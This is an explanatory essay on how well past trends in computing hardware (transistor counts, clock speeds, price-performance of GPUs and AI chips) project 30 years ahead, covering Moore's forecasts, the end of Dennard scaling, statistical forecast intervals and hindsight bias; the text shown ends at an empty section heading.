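# Projecting 30 years of computing hardware progress from past trends, and how hindsight bias distorts the projection

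## What a 30-year projection of computing hardware claims

Computing hardware has improved exponentially since the 1960s, by a roughly steady percentage each year, and many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that this will continue. The simplest version of the argument is that hardware improved by a certain factor over the last 30 years, so it will improve by a similar factor over the next 30.

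The forum essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* takes a chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, which plots the calculations per second that a dollar buys, and extends it to the present. The essay describes one continuous trend from 1900 through 2023. It therefore argues against using recent estimates, in which the figure doubles only every two or three years, to predict the future. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that most systematic AI forecasting today projects past trends forward, and warns that such trends cannot continue indefinitely.

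A transistor is a tiny electrically controlled switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Researchers measure the total work in a calculation in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

### Moore's two forecasts

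The best-known projection of hardware progress began as an argument about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain point, though, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, expected about 1,000 by 1970, and observed that it had doubled roughly every year. He saw "no reason to believe" that the rate would not hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

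According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, so he was projecting about twice as far forward as his data went back. He called the rate over the longer term "a bit more uncertain", and in an interview half a century later he described the exercise as a "wild extrapolation".

Ten years later, the most complex chips had nonetheless kept close to Moore's line. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", because designers had wasted less and less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore saw no reason for the first two trends to slow soon, but he expected at most another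 factor of four from cleverness, since the best memory designs already packed components almost as tightly as possible. With the largest source of growth nearly exhausted, he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Even so, he thought chips with several million components would be possible within ten years.

Both statements were forecasts for about ten years, not 30, and the second halved the growth rate of the first. Extending the first forecast's yearly doubling from 1965 to 1995 gives about 69 billion components on a chip. The Intel Pentium processor of 1995 had nearly 5 million, according to the Computer History Museum. Memory chips are denser than processors, so comparing against them would be fairer and would narrow this roughly 14,000-fold gap, but not close it.

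Moore's law, named by Caltech professor Carver Mead, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady interval, about every two years since 1975. Intel's *Press Kit* adds a condition that people often omit, "with minimal rise in cost". No physical principle requires the doubling. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers adopted it as a target and organised their research to hit it. That helps to explain why the trend stayed so steady, but it also means that the trend depends on companies continuing to find the target worth the expense.

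### Three quantities that share one name

"Hardware progress" can mean at least three different things, which grow at different rates and for different reasons.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which does not directly give the chip's speed or price. More transistors usually do allow more calculation. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the growth in the speed of AI chips to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements, and designs specialised for AI. Specialisation can raise speed without adding transistors.

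Price-performance is the computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys, after correcting for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives it in FLOP/s per dollar for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training because they perform many calculations at once. Price-performance can grow much more slowly than performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, compares two NVIDIA chips, the P100 of 2016 and the recent GB300. The newer chip has roughly 200 times the performance but costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times more computation per second. The 200-fold and 37-fold gains are both based on peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach.

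Training compute is the total computation, measured in FLOP, that goes into making one AI model. It depends on how many chips a company buys and how long it runs them, as well as on how good the chips are. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Over roughly the same period, the cost of training rose by a factor of 3.5 a year, while price-performance has risen by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two gives 5.2, close to the observed 5. On a logarithmic scale, which allows growth rates to be added, cheaper computation accounts for only about a quarter of the increase in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. In the estimates that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* collects, the AI developer Anthropic spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly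 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Spending cannot keep growing by a factor of 3.5 a year for 30 years, because a budget of one dollar would become about 21 quadrillion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. A 30-year projection of hardware therefore has to be about transistors per chip or price-performance, and it cannot use the recent growth rate of training compute.

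### Thirty years of doubling

If a quantity doubles every *T* years, it grows in 30 years by a factor of 2 to the power 30/*T*. A small change in *T* changes this factor a lot because *T* is in the exponent.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in 30 years | Factor after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 30 | about 1,070,000,000 |
| 18 months | 59% | 20 | about 1,050,000 |
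| 24 months | 41% | 15 | about 33,000 |
| 30 months | 32% | 12 | about 4,100 |

The 12-month row uses Moore's 1965 rate, and the 24-month row uses his 1975 rate. The 18-month figure comes from David House, an Intel executive who was estimating chip performance, not transistor counts, though popular accounts often attribute it to Moore. Confusing House's figure with Moore's 1975 rate changes the doubling time by six months and the 30-year result by a factor of 32.

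The transistor count has stayed close to the 24-month row. NVIDIA says its 2026 Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, or 168 billion on each if they are equal. That is about 34,000 times the count of the 1995 Pentium, a doubling roughly every 25 months over 31 years. The comparison is rough because Rubin is a graphics processor and the Pentium is a general-purpose one. Each piece of Rubin's silicon is also as large as the printing equipment can make it, so some of the increase came from larger area rather than smaller transistors.

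Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, has a different history. In one data series described by AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, it grew by 14.2 powers of ten in the 74 years from 1940. Thirty years at that average rate multiplies it by about 570,000. So "the improvement of the last 30 years" may mean a factor of tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands, depending on which quantity is measured and which period is used to calculate the rate.

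Uncertainty about the rate compounds in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. That range is tolerable for a one-year forecast, but over 30 years the lower rate gives about a 10,000-fold improvement and the upper rate about a 4 million-fold improvement, nearly 400 times as much. The interval covers only the error in measuring a recent rate, not the possibility that the rate will change, as it did for Moore between his first forecast and his second.

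### Why AI forecasters need the number

Some forecasters try to predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system, for example by analogy with the human brain, and how much computation a developer will be able to afford in each future year. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020. In such a model, affordable computation is price-performance multiplied by spending, with an adjustment for better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP.

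In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay that attacks forecasting AI from computation, Carl Shulman gave a practical reason for the method. He argued that computation has grown by many powers of ten over the history of AI and human labour in the field by only a few, so computation deserves the most attention as the largest source of change. Vanessa Kosoy replied that algorithms can improve even when labour is steady, because the same number of researchers can keep making discoveries. Her point limits what anyone can conclude from hardware alone, but the method still needs a price for computation decades from now.

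Suppose a system needs 10 million times more computation than today's budget buys, and that budgets and algorithms don't change. Price-performance would have to double a little over 23 times to close the gap. That would take 35 years if it doubled every 18 months, and 58 years if it doubled every 30 months. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* says that Cotra assumed the slower rate for the next 50 years, and considers even that rate too optimistic. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those from a forecasting tournament whose participants included "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Their median answers imply that the price of computation will halve only every 4.1 years. Over 30 years, that is an improvement of about 160-fold, compared with 4,100-fold at Cotra's rate.

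The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. In its 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blog *Astral Codex Ten* replied that this was one background assumption among many and that the model was still useful because it turned that assumption into a date. That is a fair reply, but the projected date in the made-up case moves by 23 years when the doubling time changes by one year, so the assumption needs evidence of its own.

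### Where hindsight comes in

Most of the evidence for a 30-year projection of computing hardware is historical, and its readers already know what happened. This can distort the projection through hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable or inevitable than it seemed beforehand.

One question is whether the past growth of hardware looks more certain today than it did to the people producing it. On a modern chart, Moore's straight line fits half a century of data. In 1965, Moore had only five data points and hedged about the longer term, and in 1975 he thought the largest cause of the growth was about to run out. A forecaster who sees only the finished chart may conclude that such trends are safe to extend, and give too narrow a range for the next 30 years.

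The other question is whether the methods that turned cheap computation into working AI look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Faster chips are of little use for AI until somebody knows what to run on them, so a projection directly from more computation to more capable machines assumes that researchers will find the right method and back it in time. The same doubt applies to the chips themselves. Moore reported in 1965 that engineers were pursuing three ways of shrinking electronics: assembling miniature separate parts, building circuits from thin films, and forming whole circuits in a semiconductor such as silicon. He expected semiconductor circuits to predominate, but wrote that many researchers thought the future lay in a combination of the three.

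## What the long-run measurements show

### Computing costs since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled the longest record of the cost of computation. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand arithmetic in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006.

A clerk, an adding machine and a Dell computer do different jobs, so their speeds are hard to compare. Nordhaus gave hand calculation a speed of 1 (roughly, adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80). He then linked several measures: addition time for early machines, a formula using memory and calculation time for computers up to about 1975, and standard test programs after that. Errors can build up across these links. As a check, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell. The timings put the machine at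 470 billion times hand speed, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

Adjusted for inflation, the price of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Hardly any of that fall came before the Second World War. Nordhaus's regression gives a decline of 0.6% a year up to 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In his test for when the trend changed, 1944 fits best, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. In an earlier paper, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in total over the century before the war.

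This is hard to reconcile with the single trend from 1900 to 2023 that the forum essay on price-performance describes. The pre-war data are poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as a factor of three. But growth of 50% a year from 1900 to 1940 would have multiplied computation per dollar by about 11 million, which is far too large an increase for errors of that size to obscure.

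Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this work to 2022, using the price of the processor alone rather than the whole computer. Both studies report logarithmic rates. Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms but label the results as percentages, so a casual reader will badly underestimate the growth. The table below converts the rates from both studies to ordinary yearly growth in computation per dollar. The rows for calculators and whole computers use Nordhaus's figures, and those for processors use Coyle and Hampton's.

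| Period | Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time | Factor if the rate held for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Calculators | 0.6% | 115 years | 1.2 |
| 1945–1955 | Whole computers | 57% | 1.5 years | 750,000 |
| 1955–1965 | Whole computers | 53% | 1.6 years | 340,000 |
| 1965–1975 | Whole computers | 44% | 1.9 years | 54,000 |
| 1975–1985 | Whole computers | 24% | 3.2 years | 650 |
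| 1985–1995 | Whole computers | 110% | 0.9 years | 4.8 billion |
| 1995–2006 | Whole computers | 84% | 1.1 years | 83 million |
| 2000–2005 | Processors | 57% | 1.5 years | 700,000 |
| 2005–2015 | Processors | 23% | 3.4 years | 500 |
| 2015–2022 | Processors | 3.3% | 21 years | 2.6 |

Growth was fast in every decade from 1945 to 2006, but the rate varied widely. Extending the previous decade's growth for another 30 years would have given a projected gain of 650-fold in 1985 and nearly 5-billion-fold in 1995. Nordhaus could not explain the slower growth of the 1960s and 1970s.

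These rates also depend on whether one measures the price of computers or the price of computation. The official US price index for computers and peripherals fell by 18% a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computer power fell by 57.5% a year over nearly the same period (both in natural logarithms). Part of the gap arises because the price of a computer includes parts that do not compute. In late 2005, for example, a Dell desktop cost $809 and the Intel processor inside it cost $218. The price of computation matters more for a forecast about AI, so Nordhaus's measure is the better one here.

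The figure for 2015–2022 is startling, but it is also the least reliable in the table. Coyle and Hampton averaged four results from SPEC, an industry suite of test programs. Computation became more expensive after 2015 on one of the four, which times a single floating-point task. Leaving that result out raises the average to about 9% a year. Chip shortages from 2020 also pushed prices up, though the slowdown began earlier. Coyle and Hampton's summary dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s and "not earlier", but their regressions show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 in three of the four results.

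### Dennard scaling and its end

Heat caused the slowdown after 2005. For about 30 years before that, chip makers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so power per unit of chip area stayed constant. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described this relationship in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling.

Suppose that a new generation of chips shrinks every length in the transistor by 30%, to 0.7 of what it was.

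1. The area of a transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so twice as many fit on the same silicon.
2. Engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same as before.
3. The capacitance, which is the amount of charge the transistor holds per volt, also falls to 0.7.
4. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock can tick about 1.4 times as fast. (The clock is the signal that paces a processor's steps.)
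5. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency. That comes to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half.

After one shrink, each transistor uses half the power, takes up half the area and runs 40% faster. A square millimetre of chip therefore holds twice as many transistors but gives off the same amount of heat, so chip makers didn't have to change the cooling system.

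Clock speeds rose accordingly. The median machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 180,000 cycles a second in the 1950s, 5.6 million in the 1970s, 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. While clock speeds were rising, performance could grow faster than the number of transistors. Nordhaus found that computer power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001. Coyle and Hampton, whose data start in 1998, find that performance grew too slowly to double every two years in any period.

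The second step failed. A transistor is off when the voltage on its control terminal is below a threshold, and to lower the supply voltage, engineers have to lower that threshold too. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By about 2005 the leakage had become a serious source of heat, and the voltage could no longer fall in proportion to transistor size.

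With the voltage fixed, the calculation in the fifth step becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, which is about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. At a constant clock speed, it still rises by about 40%. Intel cancelled two processor designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of heat.

Manufacturers kept making transistors smaller, but designers could no longer run them all faster, so they used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help with work that divides into independent parts, but do little for a task in which each step depends on the result of the one before. On many chips, some transistors also have to sit idle at any moment to keep the temperature down.

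The speed of a single processor shows the effect most clearly. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture*, put its growth at 25% a year from 1978 to 1986 and 52% from 1986 to 2003. Growth then slowed to 23% a year up to 2011, 12% up to 2015 and 3.5% after that, a rate at which speed takes 20 years to double. Coyle and Hampton find the same split in two kinds of SPEC score. The time to finish one task began to improve more slowly around 2005, while the number of tasks a machine finished in a given time kept improving at about the old pace until around 2015.

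Energy efficiency slowed as well. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues reported in 2010 that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years for roughly half a century. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reexamined the data in 2016 and found a doubling time of about 2.6 years since 2000. Over 30 years, the old rate would multiply efficiency by about 565,000 and the new one by about 3,000. Most price-performance series don't show this slowdown. Our World in Data, for example, counts only a chip's purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

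### One processor projected from 1995 to 2025

Intel introduced the Pentium Pro in November 1995, with about 5.5 million transistors and a top speed of 200 MHz (200 million clock cycles a second). Fifteen doublings, one every two years, would make each figure 32,768 times as large by 2025.

The projection for transistors is 180 billion, and NVIDIA's Blackwell processors of 2024 and 2025 have 208 billion. That is a very good result for a 30-year extrapolation, and a longer one does just as well. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the count doubled every 24 months over the 53 years from the 4004 to Blackwell.

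Blackwell and the Pentium Pro each have two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. Blackwell's dies have 104 billion transistors each, and a fast connection lets them work as one processor. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) counts such a package as a single GPU, though one could argue that it is two chips. The usual figure of 5.5 million transistors for the Pentium Pro leaves out its second die, which held cache memory and had another 15.5 million transistors in the smaller version.

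Comparing one 1995 die with a whole 2025 package therefore makes growth look slightly faster. The count per die grew about 19,000-fold, doubling every 25 months, while the count per package grew about 9,900-fold, doubling every 27 months. All of these doubling times are close to two years, so how one counts the dies does not change the conclusion.

For clock speed, the same 15 doublings give 6.5 THz, or 6.5 trillion cycles a second. The fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz, so the projection is about a thousand times too high. Most of the growth came by late 2005, when the Intel processor in the Dell ran at 3 GHz, 15 times the Pentium Pro's clock speed. Clock speeds about doubled over the next 20 years.

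A forecaster in 1995 could have extrapolated transistor counts and clock speeds with equal confidence. Clock speeds had been rising since the 1940s, before the microchip existed. People now cite transistor counts as the classic successful extrapolation partly because that trend continued after clock speeds stalled.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

GPUs avoid part of the clock-speed problem because they do many calculations at once. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 2.24 to 2.72 years.

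The doubling time depends on which GPUs are counted. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU available each month. Epoch AI suspected that the faster figure partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time, rather than faster progress in the hardware. Earlier GPU estimates that Epoch AI collected ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

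The projection also depends on whether the growth rate is held constant or allowed to change. Coyle and Hampton let the rate change in 2015 when fitting Epoch AI's GPU data, and found growth of 39% a year before then and 21% after, with a 95% confidence interval for the later rate of about 12% to 30%. Over 30 years, a constant 33% a year gives a factor of about 4,700, while 21% gives about 280. The data are essentially the same, and the difference comes from deciding whether the slowdown is real and will last.

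Newer data suggest faster progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined 102 GPUs that NVIDIA made for data centres between 2007 and 2025. In arithmetic with 16-bit numbers (a less precise format than the 32-bit numbers in the older study), speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Prices grew by 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year. At the top of the range, prices grew by 23% a year, and the power rating rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. NVIDIA improved its best GPUs partly by making them larger and more expensive.

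Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 49% a year uses a different method. It is based on what buyers spent on 24 kinds of AI chip in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, so chips that sold in larger numbers count for more. It also corrects for inflation. Without that correction the rate is 45%, so inflation accounts for about half of the gap between this estimate and the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found using uncorrected prices.

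Three years is a short period for measuring this trend. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers moved to Blackwell. A fit that ends just after such a jump will probably give a higher growth rate than one that ends just before it. The prices also aren't directly comparable. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, while the prices of NVIDIA's chips include NVIDIA's profit margin.

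In a separate calculation for leading data-centre hardware, Epoch AI instead divides the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight, which includes the cost of the server and the connections between the chips. Epoch also adjusts for inflation with a price index for the data industry rather than for consumers. Both methods are reasonable, since buyers of AI hardware do have to pay for the server. But if a change of method lowered the yearly rate from 49% to 37%, the 30-year factor would fall from about 157,000 to about 12,600, a twelvefold difference.

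### Gains from number formats and specialised circuits

Some of the recent growth comes from calculating with less precise numbers rather than improving the chip. Computers store each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact, but multiplying them takes less circuitry and memory. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

Scientific simulations often need 64 bits per number. AI developers found that neural networks work well with 16 or fewer, so NVIDIA added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. In 2017 it added tensor cores, which only multiply and add blocks of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while the first tensor cores did 64 of each.

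Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these two changes raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. The best GPUs gained 69% a year from 2007 to 2025. Removing a single factor of ten, spread over those 18 years, lowers the rate to about 48%. This calculation is only as accurate as the rough factor of ten, but compounded over 30 years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of 46.

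Rahman's lower growth rate for 16-bit performance, 36% a year, is consistent with this. Rahman treats the gains from tensor cores and new number formats as additional to the 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that these gains belong in the main series, because tensor cores are what people actually use. They have a good case when the aim is to describe the past, but it's safer to separate these gains in a projection, because only the 36% growth can continue for 30 years.

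The table gives growth in speed per dollar for several kinds of arithmetic. The first two rows use GPU data that Epoch AI compiled, with the second row using Coyle and Hampton's version of that data. The NVIDIA rows use figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the last row is Epoch AI's estimate based on spending.

| Hardware | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Factor if the rate held for 30 years |
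|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs from several makers, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 4,700 |
| GPUs from several makers, 2015–2022 | 32-bit | 21% | 280 |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 3,500 |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 29,000 |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, skipping zeros | 50% | 180,000 |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs with few 64-bit units | 64-bit | 4.9% | 4.2 |
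| AI chips that buyers chose, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for number of bits | 49% | 157,000 |

"Skipping zeros" refers to a feature NVIDIA introduced in 2020. If at least two of every four numbers in a block are zero, the chip can leave them out and double its theoretical speed. Users only get this benefit with suitable data, so counting it is generous.

The gains from lower precision and specialisation are at least partly one-off. NVIDIA's recent tensor cores support 4-bit numbers, so the industry has already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. Only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. Even if neural networks tolerated them, and each doubled speed, chips would become only four times faster. Gains from specialisation also run out. Replacing general circuits with matrix multipliers gives a huge gain the first time, but leaves fewer general circuits to replace the next time.

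Some of the chip space came from 64-bit arithmetic, whose speed on the best NVIDIA GPUs peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. A physicist who needs that precision would see much less recent progress than somebody training a language model.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which is a doubling every 1.08 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this "Huang's law" compares older chips doing 16-bit arithmetic with newer ones doing 4-bit arithmetic, and that it gives a rate of progress nearly double the one they measure. Epoch AI avoids this error in its 49% figure by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so that using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's score. The figure still includes the gain from tensor cores.

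Peak speeds can also overstate progress because a chip can only calculate as fast as numbers arrive from its memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by at most 7.8% a year. At that rate, it would improve about tenfold in 30 years, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar would improve 29,000-fold. Designers can reuse data once it is on the chip, so progress isn't strictly limited to tenfold, but a calculation that has to fetch new data at every step will get much closer to that gain.

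### Whether Moore's law was restated to fit the data

Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the law looks so reliable because people keep redefining it. Moore wrote about the number of components on the cheapest chip to manufacture. Later versions were about transistors on a processor, then processing speed, then computation per dollar, with doubling times of 12, 18 or 24 months. If people can change both the quantity and the doubling time, some version will nearly always match the data. Tuomi checked the common versions separately and concluded that they had not held over the preceding decades.

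Examples of what Tuomi meant are easy to find, even in careful work. Nordhaus writes that Moore forecast a doubling every 18 months in 1975, but Moore said about two years. To make a comparison, Epoch AI applies Moore's law to a GPU's FLOP/s instead of its transistor count.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 that the important measure was computation per dollar, not the exact doubling time of transistor counts. He argued that computation per dollar had grown exponentially through a succession of technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When one technology reached its limits, another took over, so he saw Moore's law as only the latest part of a longer trend.

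Nordhaus's data support much of this. Computation per dollar grew by about 50% a year in the 1940s and 1950s, before anyone had made an integrated circuit, so the growth does not depend on one technology. But the data don't support carrying the trend back to 1900, when mechanical calculators were barely getting cheaper. In his reply, Kurzweil concedes more than he seems to, because he claims only that growth will be exponential at some rate. That claim is very hard to refute, but it is of little use to a forecaster, since the post-war rates in Nordhaus's series alone imply anything from 650-fold to nearly 5-billion-fold growth over 30 years.

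## Statistical tests of projecting a trend as far forward as it runs back

Computing hardware has improved at very different rates in different decades, so a projection needs a range as well as a central figure. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the width of that range and tested it on the cost histories of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and milk. A forecaster who uses the last 30 years to project the next 30 can apply the formula directly.

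### The random-walk model

Forecasters often project costs by plotting their logarithm against time and fitting a straight line. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If costs are unusually low this year, the forecaster expects them to return to the line. But a manufacturer that discovers a cheaper process can keep using it, and later improvements start from the new, lower cost.

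Farmer and Lafond therefore describe cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*. The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change in *y*, which is negative for a technology getting cheaper. The last term, *n*(*t*), is a random shock with an average of zero, and the volatility, *K*, is the standard deviation of these shocks. Each shock carries over into every later year, so shocks accumulate.

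The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average past change for each year ahead. That average is the total past change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the data. With 30 years of data, the central forecast for the next 30 years is that cost will change by the same factor again. This is the simple argument for projecting hardware progress, and the model adds an estimate of its likely error.

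Suppose the forecaster has *m* years of data and a horizon of *τ* years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons.

1. New shocks will arrive. There will be *τ* of them, each with variance *K*², so together they contribute *τK*².
2. The estimated drift is slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it too. Averaging over *m* years leaves an error with variance *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats that error in each of the *τ* years, which multiplies the error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². The contribution is *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

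The variance of the forecast error is therefore *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). At short horizons, most of this variance comes from new shocks. With 30 years of data, a five-year forecast has a variance of 5.8*K*², of which 5*K*² comes from new shocks. A 60-year forecast has a variance of 180*K*², two thirds of which comes from the error in the drift.

When the horizon equals the length of the data, future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the forecast variance, which is double what it would be if the forecaster knew the true drift. With 30 years of data and a 30-year horizon, 60 yearly shocks contribute to the error instead of 30, because the estimated drift includes any good or bad luck from the past 30 years. The formula gives no reason to trust a 30-year forecast from 30 years of data but reject a 31-year one.

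### The range for transistor prices

The transistor series has 38 yearly values, a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. This drift means that the price of a transistor fell by 39% in an average year, or halved about every 17 months. The price of a transistor is closer to what Moore wrote about in 1965 than to the price of computation.

Over 30 years, the central forecast is a change of −15 in the logarithm, which is a 3.3 million-fold fall. The standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √60, or 1.86. Because the forecaster must also estimate the volatility from 30 years of data, a 95% range extends 2.05 standard deviations either way, rather than the usual 1.96. That is 3.8 in logarithms, or a factor of about 45, so the range runs from a 73,000-fold to a 146 million-fold fall.

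This calculation assumes that each year's shock is independent of the previous year's. But a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, a pattern called positive autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by carrying a fraction *θ* of each shock into the next year. Successive shocks then cancel out less often, so long-range errors grow.

Most of the series are too short to give a reliable *θ*, so they estimated a single value for all technologies. The value that best matched the actual forecast errors was 0.63. For a 30-year forecast from 30 years of data, this value raises the variance by a factor of 1.86. The average of the separate estimates for each technology was only 0.25. The table applies both values to transistors. The first row shows how narrow the range would be if the forecaster knew the true drift.

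| Assumption | Low end of 95% range | High end of 95% range | Corresponding halving times |
|---|---|---|---|
| True drift known, independent shocks | 220,000-fold fall | 48 million-fold | 20 to 14 months |
| Drift estimated, independent shocks | 73,000-fold | 146 million-fold | 22 to 13 months |
| Drift estimated, *θ* = 0.25 | 34,000-fold | 320 million-fold | 24 to 13 months |
| Drift estimated, *θ* = 0.63 | 18,000-fold | 580 million-fold | 25 to 12 months |

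The last row is the safest of the four, because only the larger *θ* agrees well with the errors in the backtest. Its range may be too wide for transistors, whose own estimate of *θ* is 0.19. The top of the range is about 32,000 times the bottom, but the corresponding halving times only vary from roughly one to two years.

### How the formula did in a backtest

A backtest makes forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and compares them with what followed. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the other 53, they estimated the drift and volatility at every possible starting year from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 had horizons of up to 20 years.

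The technologies differ greatly in drift and volatility. The cost of sequencing DNA had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, while the figures for milk were −0.02 and 0.02. So that the errors could be combined, each was divided by the volatility estimated for that technology at that date. After a further adjustment for the forecast horizon, errors for milk in the 1950s and memory chips in the 1980s should follow the same distribution if the formula is right.

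The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the version with independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With *θ* at 0.63, the formula fitted well at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. To check whether chance could explain the remaining differences, the researchers simulated thousands of datasets that obeyed the model. Between 16% and 21% of these departed from the formula by more than the real data did, depending on how they measured the departure, so the differences could easily be chance. With *θ* at 0.25, the figure was about 1% or less.

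This evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because the value *θ* = 0.63 was chosen to match the errors, which guaranteed some agreement about their overall size. But changing *θ* mostly scales long-range errors by the same proportion at every horizon, so choosing its value could not have made them grow at the right rate with the horizon.

They also tried fitting windows of up to 16 years. Errors shrank as the window lengthened, by roughly the amount expected if each technology has a constant drift. This is a reason to base a 30-year projection on all the available history rather than only the last few years.

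The backtest was harder than the transistor calculation in one respect. A 20-year forecast from five yearly changes extends four times as far forward as the data run back, and error in the estimated drift accounts for 80% of its predicted variance. The transistor forecast extends only as far forward as its data run back. But its 30-year horizon leaves more time for underlying conditions to change, and no choice of fitting window can test for that.

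### Gaps in the evidence

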